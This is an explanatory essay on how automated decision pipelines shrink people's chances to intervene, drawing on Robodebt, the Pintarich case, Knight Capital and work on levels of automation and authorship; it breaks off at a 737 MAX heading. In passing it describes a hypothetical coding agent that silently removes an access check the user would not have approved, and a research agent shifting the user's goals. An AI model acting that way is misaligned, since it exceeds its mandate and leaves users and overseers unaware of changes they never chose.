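# Automated systems and the shrinking chances for a person to intervene

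## How automated decisions run, and the argument that people are losing the chance to step in

An automated decision system turns data or an instruction into an effect on somebody's life, with machines doing some of the work that officials, clerks or operators once did. Tax authorities, banks, insurers, airlines and armed forces have run such systems for decades. More recently, companies have started using AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or making purchases, without a person directing each step. Most automated decision systems involve several linked steps. An *automated decision pipeline* is any chain of steps, some or all carried out by machines, that leads from data or an instruction to an effect in the world.

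Much of the criticism of such pipelines concerns error and bias. Another complaint is that when a machine takes over a step, the person who used to do it loses a chance to notice that something is wrong and stop. This complaint would apply even if the machine made no more mistakes than the person did, because it is about who can still act when a mistake occurs.

### A benefits office, before and after

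A hypothetical welfare office wants to recover money it has overpaid. Every night a program compares the income that claimants reported with the income in tax records, and flags each mismatch as a possible overpayment. A statistical model scores and ranks the flags by how likely each debt is to be real. For every flag above a set score, another program calculates the sum and issues a decision that the claimant owes it. A mailing system sends the claimant a letter with the decision, and twenty-eight days later the payment system begins to deduct money from the claimant's benefit.

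*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats output, decision and action as distinct events, each with its own control. In the benefits office, the score is an output, the finding of a debt is a decision and the deduction is an action. The office could audit its scores every month without anyone monitoring the deductions.

A generation earlier the same office did all of this by hand, and the places where somebody could pause a case were different.

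| Step | Who could pause it then | Who can pause it now |
|---|---|---|
| Data match | The caseworker comparing the two records, who might spot a misspelt employer | Nobody, for a single case |
| Score | The caseworker choosing which files to open | Nobody, for a single case |
| Decision | The caseworker, after ringing the claimant, and the supervisor who signed | A caseworker who happens to open the case on a dashboard and press "hold" |
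| Letter | The caseworker who wrote it | The same caseworker, until that night's mailing |
| Deduction | The finance clerk who keyed it in | A caseworker, if the claimant disputes the debt within 28 days |

A *point of intervention* is a step at which a particular person can still change, halt or decline the process. The definition specifies a person because a step may be open to one and closed to another. For example, the claimant has 28 days to object, but the caseworker cannot act on the case until the claimant does. The word "still" excludes remedies such as a refund, which may help but comes too late to prevent the deduction. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, starts with physical processes, such as a self-parking car that the driver halts while a group of small children goes by, and then extends the idea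 to decisions about single cases. A person might reject such a decision, modify it, or alter the data or threshold behind it for that case. Herrmann counts these as interventions because they are temporary and the automated process resumes afterwards. An engineer who permanently raises the benefits office's threshold has reconfigured the system rather than intervened in it.

Nobody designed most of the older pauses. They existed because people had to move paper files by hand, and anyone holding a file could delay it. Because the pauses were unplanned, they are easy to lose. People planning a project to send letters faster, for example, will not list the caseworker's chance to reconsider among the things they are removing.

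The example is invented, but Australia's Robodebt scheme of the later 2010s worked in much the same way. Officials had earlier used mismatches between tax and welfare records to choose files for manual review. Under the scheme, a mismatch could itself lead to a debt. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission into the scheme found a set of business rules that could take only defined actions on the data received, and called it "extremely rigid". The commission also named "removing the human element" at the outset as a key factor in the harm, in a passage reproduced in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

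Officials who decide cases themselves can be unfair as well as kind. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch office that once awarded student grants. Its officials knew many of the students, rang them to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. From the mid-1960s computers took over the work, at first only storing records and printing decisions. Each step the office automated had to follow a standard form, which left officials less room for judgement. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a *system-level bureaucracy*, in which software designers and system analysts are the key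 actors and the officials who once weighed individual cases have disappeared.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of people's role in such a pipeline mostly use two terms. A *human in the loop* usually means someone who must approve each action, while a *human on the loop* watches and may step in. The overview *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents the two as complementary and says the on-the-loop arrangement scales better, since one supervisor can watch many processes.

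*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation, it meant an operator who prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it meant someone who authorises a consequential act, and in machine learning it meant someone whose feedback or labels help to train a model. A manager who could in theory overrule a hiring program and an annotator who labels photographs may therefore both count as humans in the loop, though their roles have almost nothing in common.

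Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting the cases by the person's causal role in the decision. They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce its decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it. They liken the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. For example, a caseworker is in the loop if debt letters pile up unsent when the caseworker is off sick, but at most on the loop if the letters go out as usual.

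The definition deliberately leaves out the quality of anyone's judgement. Someone who must click "approve" before each deduction is in the loop, even if they click without thinking. A supervisor on the loop who studies a case carefully and lets it pass has made no causal difference to that case, though they might have stopped a bad decision. A person's role also depends on which process is being considered. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to correct. The driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and unable to intervene in the braking as it happens. A benefits office that required a signature only for large debts would put its caseworkers in the same mixed position.

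### The scale of automation

Engineers had a finer vocabulary than this by the late 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated machines for underwater work, set out ten levels between full human control and full computer control. Their target was a popular notion that a system was either automated or it was not, as Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recalls; critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, which the report had never set out to do. The scale usually circulates in a version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. In paraphrase:

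1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should.
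10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The change from level 5 to level 7 matters most for intervention. At level 5, each debt the benefits office's program proposes waits until a caseworker approves it. If the caseworker is busy, the office gets its money late. At level 6, the program lists the debts on Monday and sends the letters on Friday unless someone objects. A busy caseworker no longer delays the office's money, and the claimant bears the risk because the letters go out even if nobody has reviewed them. Baum and Laux argue that this changes the person's role in kind, from approving each debt to being able to stop it, although it is only one more step on the scale.

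At level 7, the caseworker learns of the debt after the letter has gone. The caseworker may be well informed and may be able to put things right later, but can no longer stop that letter. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), reports that an important level was missing between 6 and 7 and adds it as level 6.5. At this level, the machine announces what it is about to do and does it immediately, so that the person is at least not taken by surprise.

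The scale doesn't specify how long the veto lasts. A system that allows three weeks and one that allows three seconds are both level 6, though only the first would give a caseworker time to ring an employer. Steps in the same pipeline can also be at different levels. The benefits office might score at level 10, issue decisions at level 6 and deduct at level 7. Darapaneni and colleagues treat the autonomy of AI agents as an organisation's choice for each class of task. As autonomy increases, the human role moves from making decisions, to approving certain actions, to monitoring a fleet of agents with a kill switch to stop them.

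A deeper objection to any single scale of levels is that it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim high on both. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically but lets the photographer choose when to press the shutter. If Shneiderman is right, a pipeline that shuts people out reflects a choice about its design.

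### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the problem with fast machines 18 years before the scale appeared. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article adapted from a lecture, Wiener (1960) rejected the assumption that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. He allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, come to understand any machine they build. But that understanding may come after the machine has finished its task, so that criticism is "ineffective until long after it is relevant". Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react to what he sees.

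Besides speed, Wiener worried about whether operators would know when to intervene. A person needs both the power to change the machine's course and enough information to know when to do so. Wiener compared an operator who lacks this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because they get no feedback about their body's position. He thought learning machines made this problem worse. Programs of the day could outplay their own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Automatic programming also left designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reached its conclusions.

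Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows that people can lose the chance to step in even when the machine is not fast. The factory runs on a program for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the line on any working day but saw no reason to. An *intervention window* is the time between when someone can first notice a problem and when it is too late to prevent its effect. The window shrinks if the machine acts faster or if information about the problem arrives later.

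Wiener concluded that when an action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He was calling for *upstream control*, in which people set goals, limits and permissions beforehand. He urged people to use their full powers of imagination, but offered no other method for becoming sure.

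### The argument in four premises

These strands fit together into an argument:

1. **Relocation.** Automation moves choices from the person at the point of action to designers, deployers or the system.
2. **Compression.** Automation makes points of intervention fewer and shorter.
3. **Usability.** At the points that remain, people often lack the attention, knowledge or authority they would need to use them.
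4. **Control.** Controlling a process, and answering for it, requires a usable chance to intervene.

Automation therefore reduces people's control over outcomes and their accountability for them, unless someone deliberately builds in points where a person can intervene in practice.

The argument rests mainly on compression and usability. Together they imply that usable chances to intervene become scarce, and the control premise adds that this scarcity means a loss of control and answerability. Relocation answers the objection that control has moved along with the choices. The designer who set the benefits office's threshold did make a choice, but made it before any particular claimant's file existed, and is not watching when the file comes through.

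The first three premises describe what tends to happen in offices, cockpits and markets, so evidence can count for or against them. The control premise is about what control and responsibility are, which evidence of that kind cannot settle. The old pauses existed mostly because people were needed to do the work, so if the argument is right, the pauses will disappear when people are no longer needed. The "unless" in the conclusion leaves open the possibility that people could put them back.

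The four premises come from different fields. Relocation comes from the study of public administration, where Bovens and Zouridis described discretion passing from caseworkers to software designers. Compression comes from Wiener and cybernetics. Usability comes from research on human operators. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation may expand the problems with the operator that it was supposed to remove, and Mitchell and colleagues think that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. The control premise draws on philosophical work on responsibility and on the debate over *meaningful human control* of weapons. Herrmann supports part of it by arguing that the power to review a process is inseparable from the power to intervene in it. No single author put the four together as one argument, and none of these writers is responsible for any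 flaw in how they are combined.

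## Who is the author of an action that a system shapes or carries out

The relocation premise is that automation moves choices away from the person at the point of action. But people contribute to an action in several ways, and a machine can take over one of these without changing who does the rest. In the hypothetical benefits office, an employer who files a payroll return helps to *cause* a claimant's debt letter, and whoever prints and posts the letter *executes* it. The *author* is the person whose judgement determined that the office should demand money from this claimant. When officials worked from paper files, the caseworker usually both made that judgement and posted the letter, so nobody needed to distinguish the two roles.

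### What an author settles

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which shaped much of the later philosophy of action, describes a man who moves his arm to pump water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has poisoned the source, so he also poisons the people who live there. Anscombe counts this as one action with several true descriptions. He may do it intentionally under one description and not under another, and we can find out which by asking him why he is doing it. If he doesn't know about the poison, he will reject the question "Why are you poisoning them?" but can easily answer "Why are you pumping?" Anscombe also imagines a man who knows about the poison but only wants his pay and is doing his usual job. On her account, he intentionally fills the cistern but does not intentionally fill it with *poisoned* water, which doesn't settle whether he is to blame.

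Donald Davidson drew the boundary more widely, arguing in the essay "Agency" (1971) that a person is the agent of an event if they did it intentionally under at least one description. If a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a burglar, then alerting the burglar is also something he did. By the same standard, a clerk who presses "send" on a batch of letters has sent every letter in it, including any the clerk hasn't read. That seems right as an account of who did what, but it is too broad as an account of authorship, because the clerk may have decided nothing about what any letter demands.

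The idea of settling comes from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans. Once a person forms an intention, they can stop deliberating about what to do, and they will not normally reopen the question without a reason. Plans are also partial. Someone who decides in March to visit a sister in June has settled on the visit and will choose a train later to fit that plan.

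Together, these accounts suggest that a person is the author of a feature of an action if their judgement settled it, so that a different judgement would have led to a different action, and if they knew what they were settling. What they need to know depends on how the action is described, as it does for the man at the pump. This test applies to each feature separately, because the amount, recipient and date of a payment can each have a different author, and one of them may have none.

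### Four cases

A tenant sets up a standing order to pay the landlord $1,500 on the first of every month. The tenant is asleep when the money leaves the account but is still the author of the payment, because the order fixed the payee, the amount and the date, and the bank's computers only carried it out. This is the strongest example for those who object to the whole premise on the grounds that delegating an action is itself a way of authoring it.

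The objection is right about the standing order, but it applies only to what the tenant has instructed. When the tenant pays for electricity by direct debit, the tenant decides who gets the money, but the company decides how much to take each month. If the tenant moves out and forgets to cancel the standing order for the rent, the next payment still carries out the tenant's decision, but that decision was to pay for a home the tenant lived in. Somebody who paid the rent by hand would notice the change by the first of the month at the latest, whereas the standing order goes through unless the tenant remembers to cancel it.

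When a clerk signs a refusal that a program drafted, the clerk executes the refusal, but whether the clerk is also its author depends on what happened before the signature. The clerk is its author if they read the file, agreed with the draft and would have rejected it had they disagreed. Similarly, a letter that a minister signs is the minister's own even when someone else wrote it. A clerk who signs 200 refusals an hour without looking at them is more like Anscombe's man who wants his pay.

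Australian judges have ruled on a very similar question. A taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, owed about $822,000 in tax and had asked the tax office to waive interest of roughly $344,000. In December 2014 the office sent him a letter accepting a lump sum of $839,115.43, which the letter described as including the estimated interest, according to Accountants Daily. He paid it. The officer who issued the letter had typed details into a "template bulk issue letter" and had not read the result before it went out. He could not explain how the crucial words had got there, according to a case note from the law-firm network Primerus. The office later told Mr Pintarich that it would waive only part of the interest.

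The court had to decide whether the letter was a decision to waive the rest. The first judge found that it was not, because neither the letter nor the circumstances showed the deliberation that a decision by the authorised officer required, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges agreed. Justice Kerr dissented, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as The Tax Institute (2018) records. The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2021) quotes Kerr as saying that complex decisions without human mental processes are "rapidly becoming unexceptional".

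The majority in effect held that there is no decision without an author. This fits the philosophical distinction, but it did not help Mr Pintarich, who had paid relying on a letter with the Deputy Commissioner's name printed in the signature block. The ruling also has the awkward consequence that an office can disown its letters more easily the less attention it gives them.

A driver who follows a navigation app is in nearly the opposite position to the sleeping tenant. The driver turns the wheel at every junction, but has decided only on the destination and on doing what the app suggests. The program selected the streets, and the people behind it decided that it should minimise travel time. If a passenger asks, "Why are you turning left here?", the honest answer is "Because that's the route", which is a reason for following the app but hardly a reason for turning left. A driver who knows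 the roads can easily take the choice back at any junction. Still, the case shows that a person can carry out an action while deciding very little about it, so being present at the point of action is a poor guide to authorship.

In the last case, a user tells a coding agent only to make a slow web page load faster. The agent rewrites some database queries, which the user would have approved, but it also removes a check on who may see which records, which the user would not have approved. In Bratman's terms, the user had a partial plan and a program filled in the rest. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe research agents similarly. The agent determines the means, such as which sources to trust and how to weigh conflicting ones, and the user keeps control of the ends. But the agent can change the ends too. In one of their examples, an agent writing a climate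 report shifts the analysis from the costs of mitigation to the ethics of adaptation.

Mukherjee and Chang conclude that user and machine contributions become so entangled that nobody can reliably attribute a given element to either. That seems too strong for the web page. A log would show who asked for speed and at which step the check disappeared. It would not show anyone deciding to remove the check, because the user did not know about it and the agent's developers had never heard of the page. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to stop tracing origins where tracing fails, and to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent when allocating rights and responsibility. Copyright, for example, would go to the person who orchestrated the work. This may be a sensible legal rule, but it assigns an author by convention, which courts would need to do only if the relocation premise were true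 of such cases.

People who delegate to other people also leave the means open. A homeowner who tells a builder to make the house warmer has not chosen the insulation. But the builder is another person, who can choose a material and explain why. Whether a program could ever be an author in that sense is a question about machine minds. The premise does not depend on the answer, because either way the user no longer makes the choice.

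### How much people feel they did

Psychologists can test whether people who only approve a machine's choice, like the signing clerk, feel that the result is theirs. Most of the experiments use *intentional binding*, an effect in which people judge the same interval between a movement and its outcome to be shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is physically similar but involuntary. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

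Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory supervise a simulated aircraft. None had particular expertise in controlling one. On each trial another aircraft appeared on the flight path, ringed in red. Somebody or something then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the participant estimated the delay. The researchers varied who did what:

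| Condition | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic choice | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic choice and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automatic control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The more steps the computer performed, the longer the delay seemed (F(3,36) = 26.15, p < .01). This effect was large, with automation level accounting for 69 per cent of the variation that remained after the analysis removed other effects. Participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and these ratings fell with each increase in automation (F(3,36) = 46.20, p < .01). Within each person, longer delay estimates went with lower ratings (average correlation −0.84), although each correlation rests on only four points. At the shortest delay, automation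 made no significant difference to the estimates.

The most interesting comparison is among the three conditions in which participants pressed the button. The press was the same each time, but participants felt less that they had caused the manoeuvre when the computer had chosen the heading, and less still when it had also set the heading. The comparison with full automation is weaker because participants did not press the button in that condition and instead timed the delay from a green light and a sound.

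*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) reports a similar result from a larger experiment with a much simpler task. The researchers asked 180 people to reproduce the interval between a keypress and a tone. Those who chose when to press made the interval 29 milliseconds too short on average. Those who pressed when the computer prompted them made it 31 milliseconds too long, and those who watched the computer trigger the tone made it 84 milliseconds too long. Individual estimates varied by several hundred milliseconds, so the averages describe groups and are almost no guide to any one operator. Having to remember eight letters instead of two lengthened the estimates only in the prompted group, from about 2 to 61 milliseconds too long. In a companion article, *Human-machine sense of agency*, the same team used shorter delays and again found the strongest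 binding with the least automation. Zanatto and colleagues also cite two earlier driving studies in which driver support reduced the sense of agency.

Other results make it doubtful that binding measures agency at all. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that people also perceive the interval as shorter when a machine presses the key, and argued that the effect comes from seeing one thing cause another. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues put people in virtual reality and found about as much binding when they watched a virtual hand press the button as when they pressed it themselves. If Buehner is right, the aircraft experiment may show that people saw a weaker causal link as automation increased, and their own intentions may have played no special role. The explicit ratings avoid this problem, but participants could easily have guessed what the researchers expected.

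People's reports of control also don't always match how much control they had. In a 2015 experiment, Wen Wen, Atsushi Yamashita and Hajime Asama asked people to steer a moving dot into a square, and in one condition the computer ignored their mistaken commands. Participants did better and felt *more* in control in that condition, even though the computer had discarded a large share of their commands. A lane-keeping system that quietly corrects the steering might well have the same effect on a driver.

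People can therefore author an action without feeling agency, or feel more agency than their part in it warrants. The tenant is the author of the rent payment but feels nothing when it goes out, while the people steering the dot felt responsible for a path that the computer had partly chosen. The experiments cannot establish that choices have moved, but they suggest that someone whose only job is to release a machine's choice may feel that the outcome is hardly their doing.

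### What people hand over to things

The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour used *delegation* to mean something broader than giving orders. A town that wants drivers to slow down near a school can post a police officer there or install a speed bump. In his 1994 essay "On Technical Mediation", Latour observes that the bump changes drivers' reasons as well as their speed. Instead of slowing down to protect children, as they would when obeying a sign, they slow down to protect their suspension. The bump keeps enforcing the town's decision after the people who made it have gone home. It also slows ambulances, which an officer would have waved through.

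Latour's account explains how a choice can stay in force with nobody present to make it, and why it becomes cruder. Latour also concluded, more radically, that action belongs to whole associations of people and things. On this view, it is a mistake to look for an author in the benefits office, because claimants, software, statutes and envelopes all act together. This is a fair description of what causes an outcome, but the power to settle what happens is not so easily spread across people and things. For example, a parent who thinks a speed bump is too high has to try to persuade the council, because a bump can't respond to reasons.

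The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek focuses on how technology shapes what people see and consider before they act, which he calls *mediation*. *Moralizing Technology* (2011) uses the ultrasound scan in pregnancy as its main example. The scan presents the fetus as a separate being and a possible patient, and allows doctors to measure a fold at the neck that indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Expectant parents then have to decide about further tests, and perhaps about abortion, which earlier generations did not have to do. The scan adds to the parents' choices, though many might have preferred not to have to decide.

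The oldest objection to the relocation premise is that tools have always shaped what people do, and it is strongest here. In the old benefits office, a caseworker could record only what the paper form had a box for. Verbeek holds that there is no unmediated action to return to. The relocation premise would not be worth stating if it meant only that technology influences choices, since that is as true of the pencil as of the computer.

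The premise has to be that the person at the point of action no longer decides what happens. This isn't true of ultrasound, since the parents still decide, or of a ranked list of suspected debts, as long as the caseworker can open any file on it. But if the caseworker can see only the files above a cut-off, whoever set the cut-off has decided what happens to the others. Mediation, where a system shapes a person's decision, can gradually lead to relocation, where the decision is made elsewhere, and it may be hard to say when the change happened.

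### From street level to system level

Michael Lipsky used the term *street-level bureaucrats* for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have real discretion over benefits and penalties. Bovens and Zouridis studied what happened to these employees in two Dutch agencies, and found a stage between street-level and system-level bureaucracy that they call *screen-level bureaucracy*. By the early 1980s, officers in the student grants office could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. In practice they pressed a button to accept it, though the law still treated them as the people who assessed the applications.

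A new Student Finance Act in 1986 ended the pretence. Form processors replaced the officers and typed in what students had written, and the computer decided each case and printed the result. A person assessed the case only if the student formally objected. Within about a decade, students had begun to enter the data themselves, and the form processors were being phased out too.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them go with a warning. If the driver did not pay a fine, a public prosecutor could lower it or drop the case, and the driver could then explain the circumstances to a judge. From 1990, cameras photographed number plates and computers at a central agency turned the data into fines. The prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine on the grounds that a traffic sign had been missing. At first, the agency left its telephone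 number off the notices because it did not want drivers to contact it.

According to Bovens and Zouridis, the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who took over the officials' discretion were policy makers. They had to define vague terms and turn statutes into decision trees, and they could make mistakes. An administrative court rejected the way they had translated the rules on students' travel expenses into the system.

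In both cases some of the discretion also went to the legislature, which the emphasis on designers obscures. The 1986 Act specified in detail how to assess a student, and the traffic reform replaced a judgement about each driver with a standard penalty. Citizens can read a statute and vote against the party that passed it, a check they never had on the head of department who judged students by their cars. Bovens and Zouridis accept that automation leaves less room for arbitrary treatment, and cite research that found better legal quality in decisions fully supported by expert systems. They confine their account to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow.

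Their account works best where designers know what they are deciding and have the authority to decide it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, few of the people involved had both the knowledge and the authority.

### Robodebt

Australian law sets most income support by what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office holds totals that employers report, often for a whole year. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated fortnightly earnings by *income averaging*, in which a program divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Suppose someone earns $26,000 between July and December, at $2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income for those months. If the employer gave the whole financial year as the period, averaging assigns them $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights,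 and they appear to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. Carney (2018), a former member of the tribunal that heard such cases, compared the method to inferring Australia's droughts and floods from its average yearly rainfall.

Before Robodebt, officials manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest and likeliest discrepancies, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply more precise figures. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Its designers treated the tax data as correct unless the recipient disproved it, which reversed the burden of proof. People had to account for earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had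 told them to keep payslips for six months. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system averaged their income, raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

Officials here removed the pauses on purpose because the predicted savings depended on it, whereas many of the pauses in the old benefits office disappeared because nobody had thought about them. Staff who had taken advice on "behavioural insights" left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. By September 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had once reviewed in a year.

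Some recipients logged on and confirmed that the employer's name and the total were right, which they often were. Nobody had warned them that the system would use this answer to average their income and raise a debt. In Anscombe's terms, they intentionally confirmed a figure but did not intentionally admit to owing anything. The department could still record that they had agreed with the data.

By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge put the scheme's unlawful debts at a total of at least $1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, which it agreed to refund along with a further $112 million. The judge also described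 objections from people who had contemplated suicide, and from a mother whose son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money that she says he did not owe. After an appeal, the court approved another $475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Employees of the Department of Human Services conceived the scheme in late 2014. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 included the advice that the law would have to change, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that officials should develop the scheme and work on the necessary changes. Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no legislation was necessary and, falsely,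 that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.

Formal authority therefore lay with a committee whose papers left out the central rule. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled officers at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Royal Commission had earlier made adverse findings against Morrison, who it said had understood that the proposal involved averaging, and against Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that neither they nor the two other officials it investigated had engaged in corrupt conduct.

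The government also settled the rule through more than one decision. The Royal Commission thought that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but ministers and officials chose to continue it. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent Social Services a draft advice agreeing with the tribunal members, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. The government stopped using averaging as the sole proof of a debt only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that it could not support one. An official who knows what a rule does and lets it continue is partly its author, even if somebody else wrote it.

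The rule had authors, though it took two inquiries to establish who had known what. It is much harder to find an author for any particular debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies genuinely consult frontline staff when designing new programs and open their business rules to independent experts. These measures would help people catch a bad rule, but they would not show whether a particular claimant had worked in a particular fortnight, which the scheme's designers could not have known when they wrote the rule.

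Robodebt is a problem for the relocation premise as it stands, because the premise implies that someone else makes any choice the caseworker no longer makes. Officials and ministers in Canberra did take over the choice of method. But when the system raised a debt from averages alone, nobody judged that the person had been overpaid. Compliance officers used to make that judgement about 20,000 times a year, after contacting people and writing to their employers.

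## How much time is left to intervene

At its height, Robodebt sent out as many notices in a week as Australian compliance officers had once reviewed in a year. Checking every notice would have left the same officers about a fiftieth of the time they once had for each. The compression premise is the generalisation from such cases that automation gives people fewer chances to intervene and less time for each. Whether that time is too short depends on how long a person needs to intervene.

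### The time a person needs

Before the intervention window closes, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the stop has to take effect. If *W* is the length of the window, intervention is possible only if

*W* ≥ noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + waiting for the stop to take effect

The delay before an intervention takes effect is easy to forget. Suppose a "hold" in the hypothetical benefits office takes an hour to reach the mailing system. A caseworker who spots a mistake at half past five and immediately places a hold cannot stop a letter that leaves at six.

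Caseworkers also have to divide their time among many cases. If the program flags 400 debts in an eight-hour day, a single reviewer has 72 seconds for each. If a file takes six minutes to understand, the reviewer can read at most 80 that day, even without taking breaks or spending any time on decisions. At least 320 approvals therefore cannot be based on a full reading. Reading every file would take five people a full day.

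The 320 unread decisions aren't necessarily wrong. If 5 per cent of the flags are mistaken, 20 of the 400 claimants owe nothing. A reviewer who picks 80 files at random will on average come across four of them, and the other 16 will get letters. The reviewer could do better by starting with the doubtful cases, but would then rely on the program's own scores to find them.

### Machine speed: Knight Capital

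Knight Capital was a US stockbroker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, processed 212 small orders incorrectly. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

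The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, traces the fault to a technician who installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so the switch still turned it on at the eighth server. Engineers had also moved the counter that signalled when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg, so it kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying these findings.

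Knight's staff had a chance to intervene well before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From 8.01, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account, but they could not quickly trace them because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not show the account's $2 million limit. Technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

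Knight's staff had long enough to disconnect the router in the 45 minutes that the fault lasted, even though the case is famous as an example of machines acting too fast for people. No one could have intervened in a single trade, but the loss built up over many trades, so disconnecting the router at any point would have prevented further unwanted ones. The speed of trading made delay extremely expensive. Staff spent the time trying to understand the fault, which they did not need to do before disconnecting the router, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect it. The SEC also faulted the firm for having no pre-set limit that would have blocked the orders automatically.

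### Wrong assumptions about people: the Boeing 737 MAX

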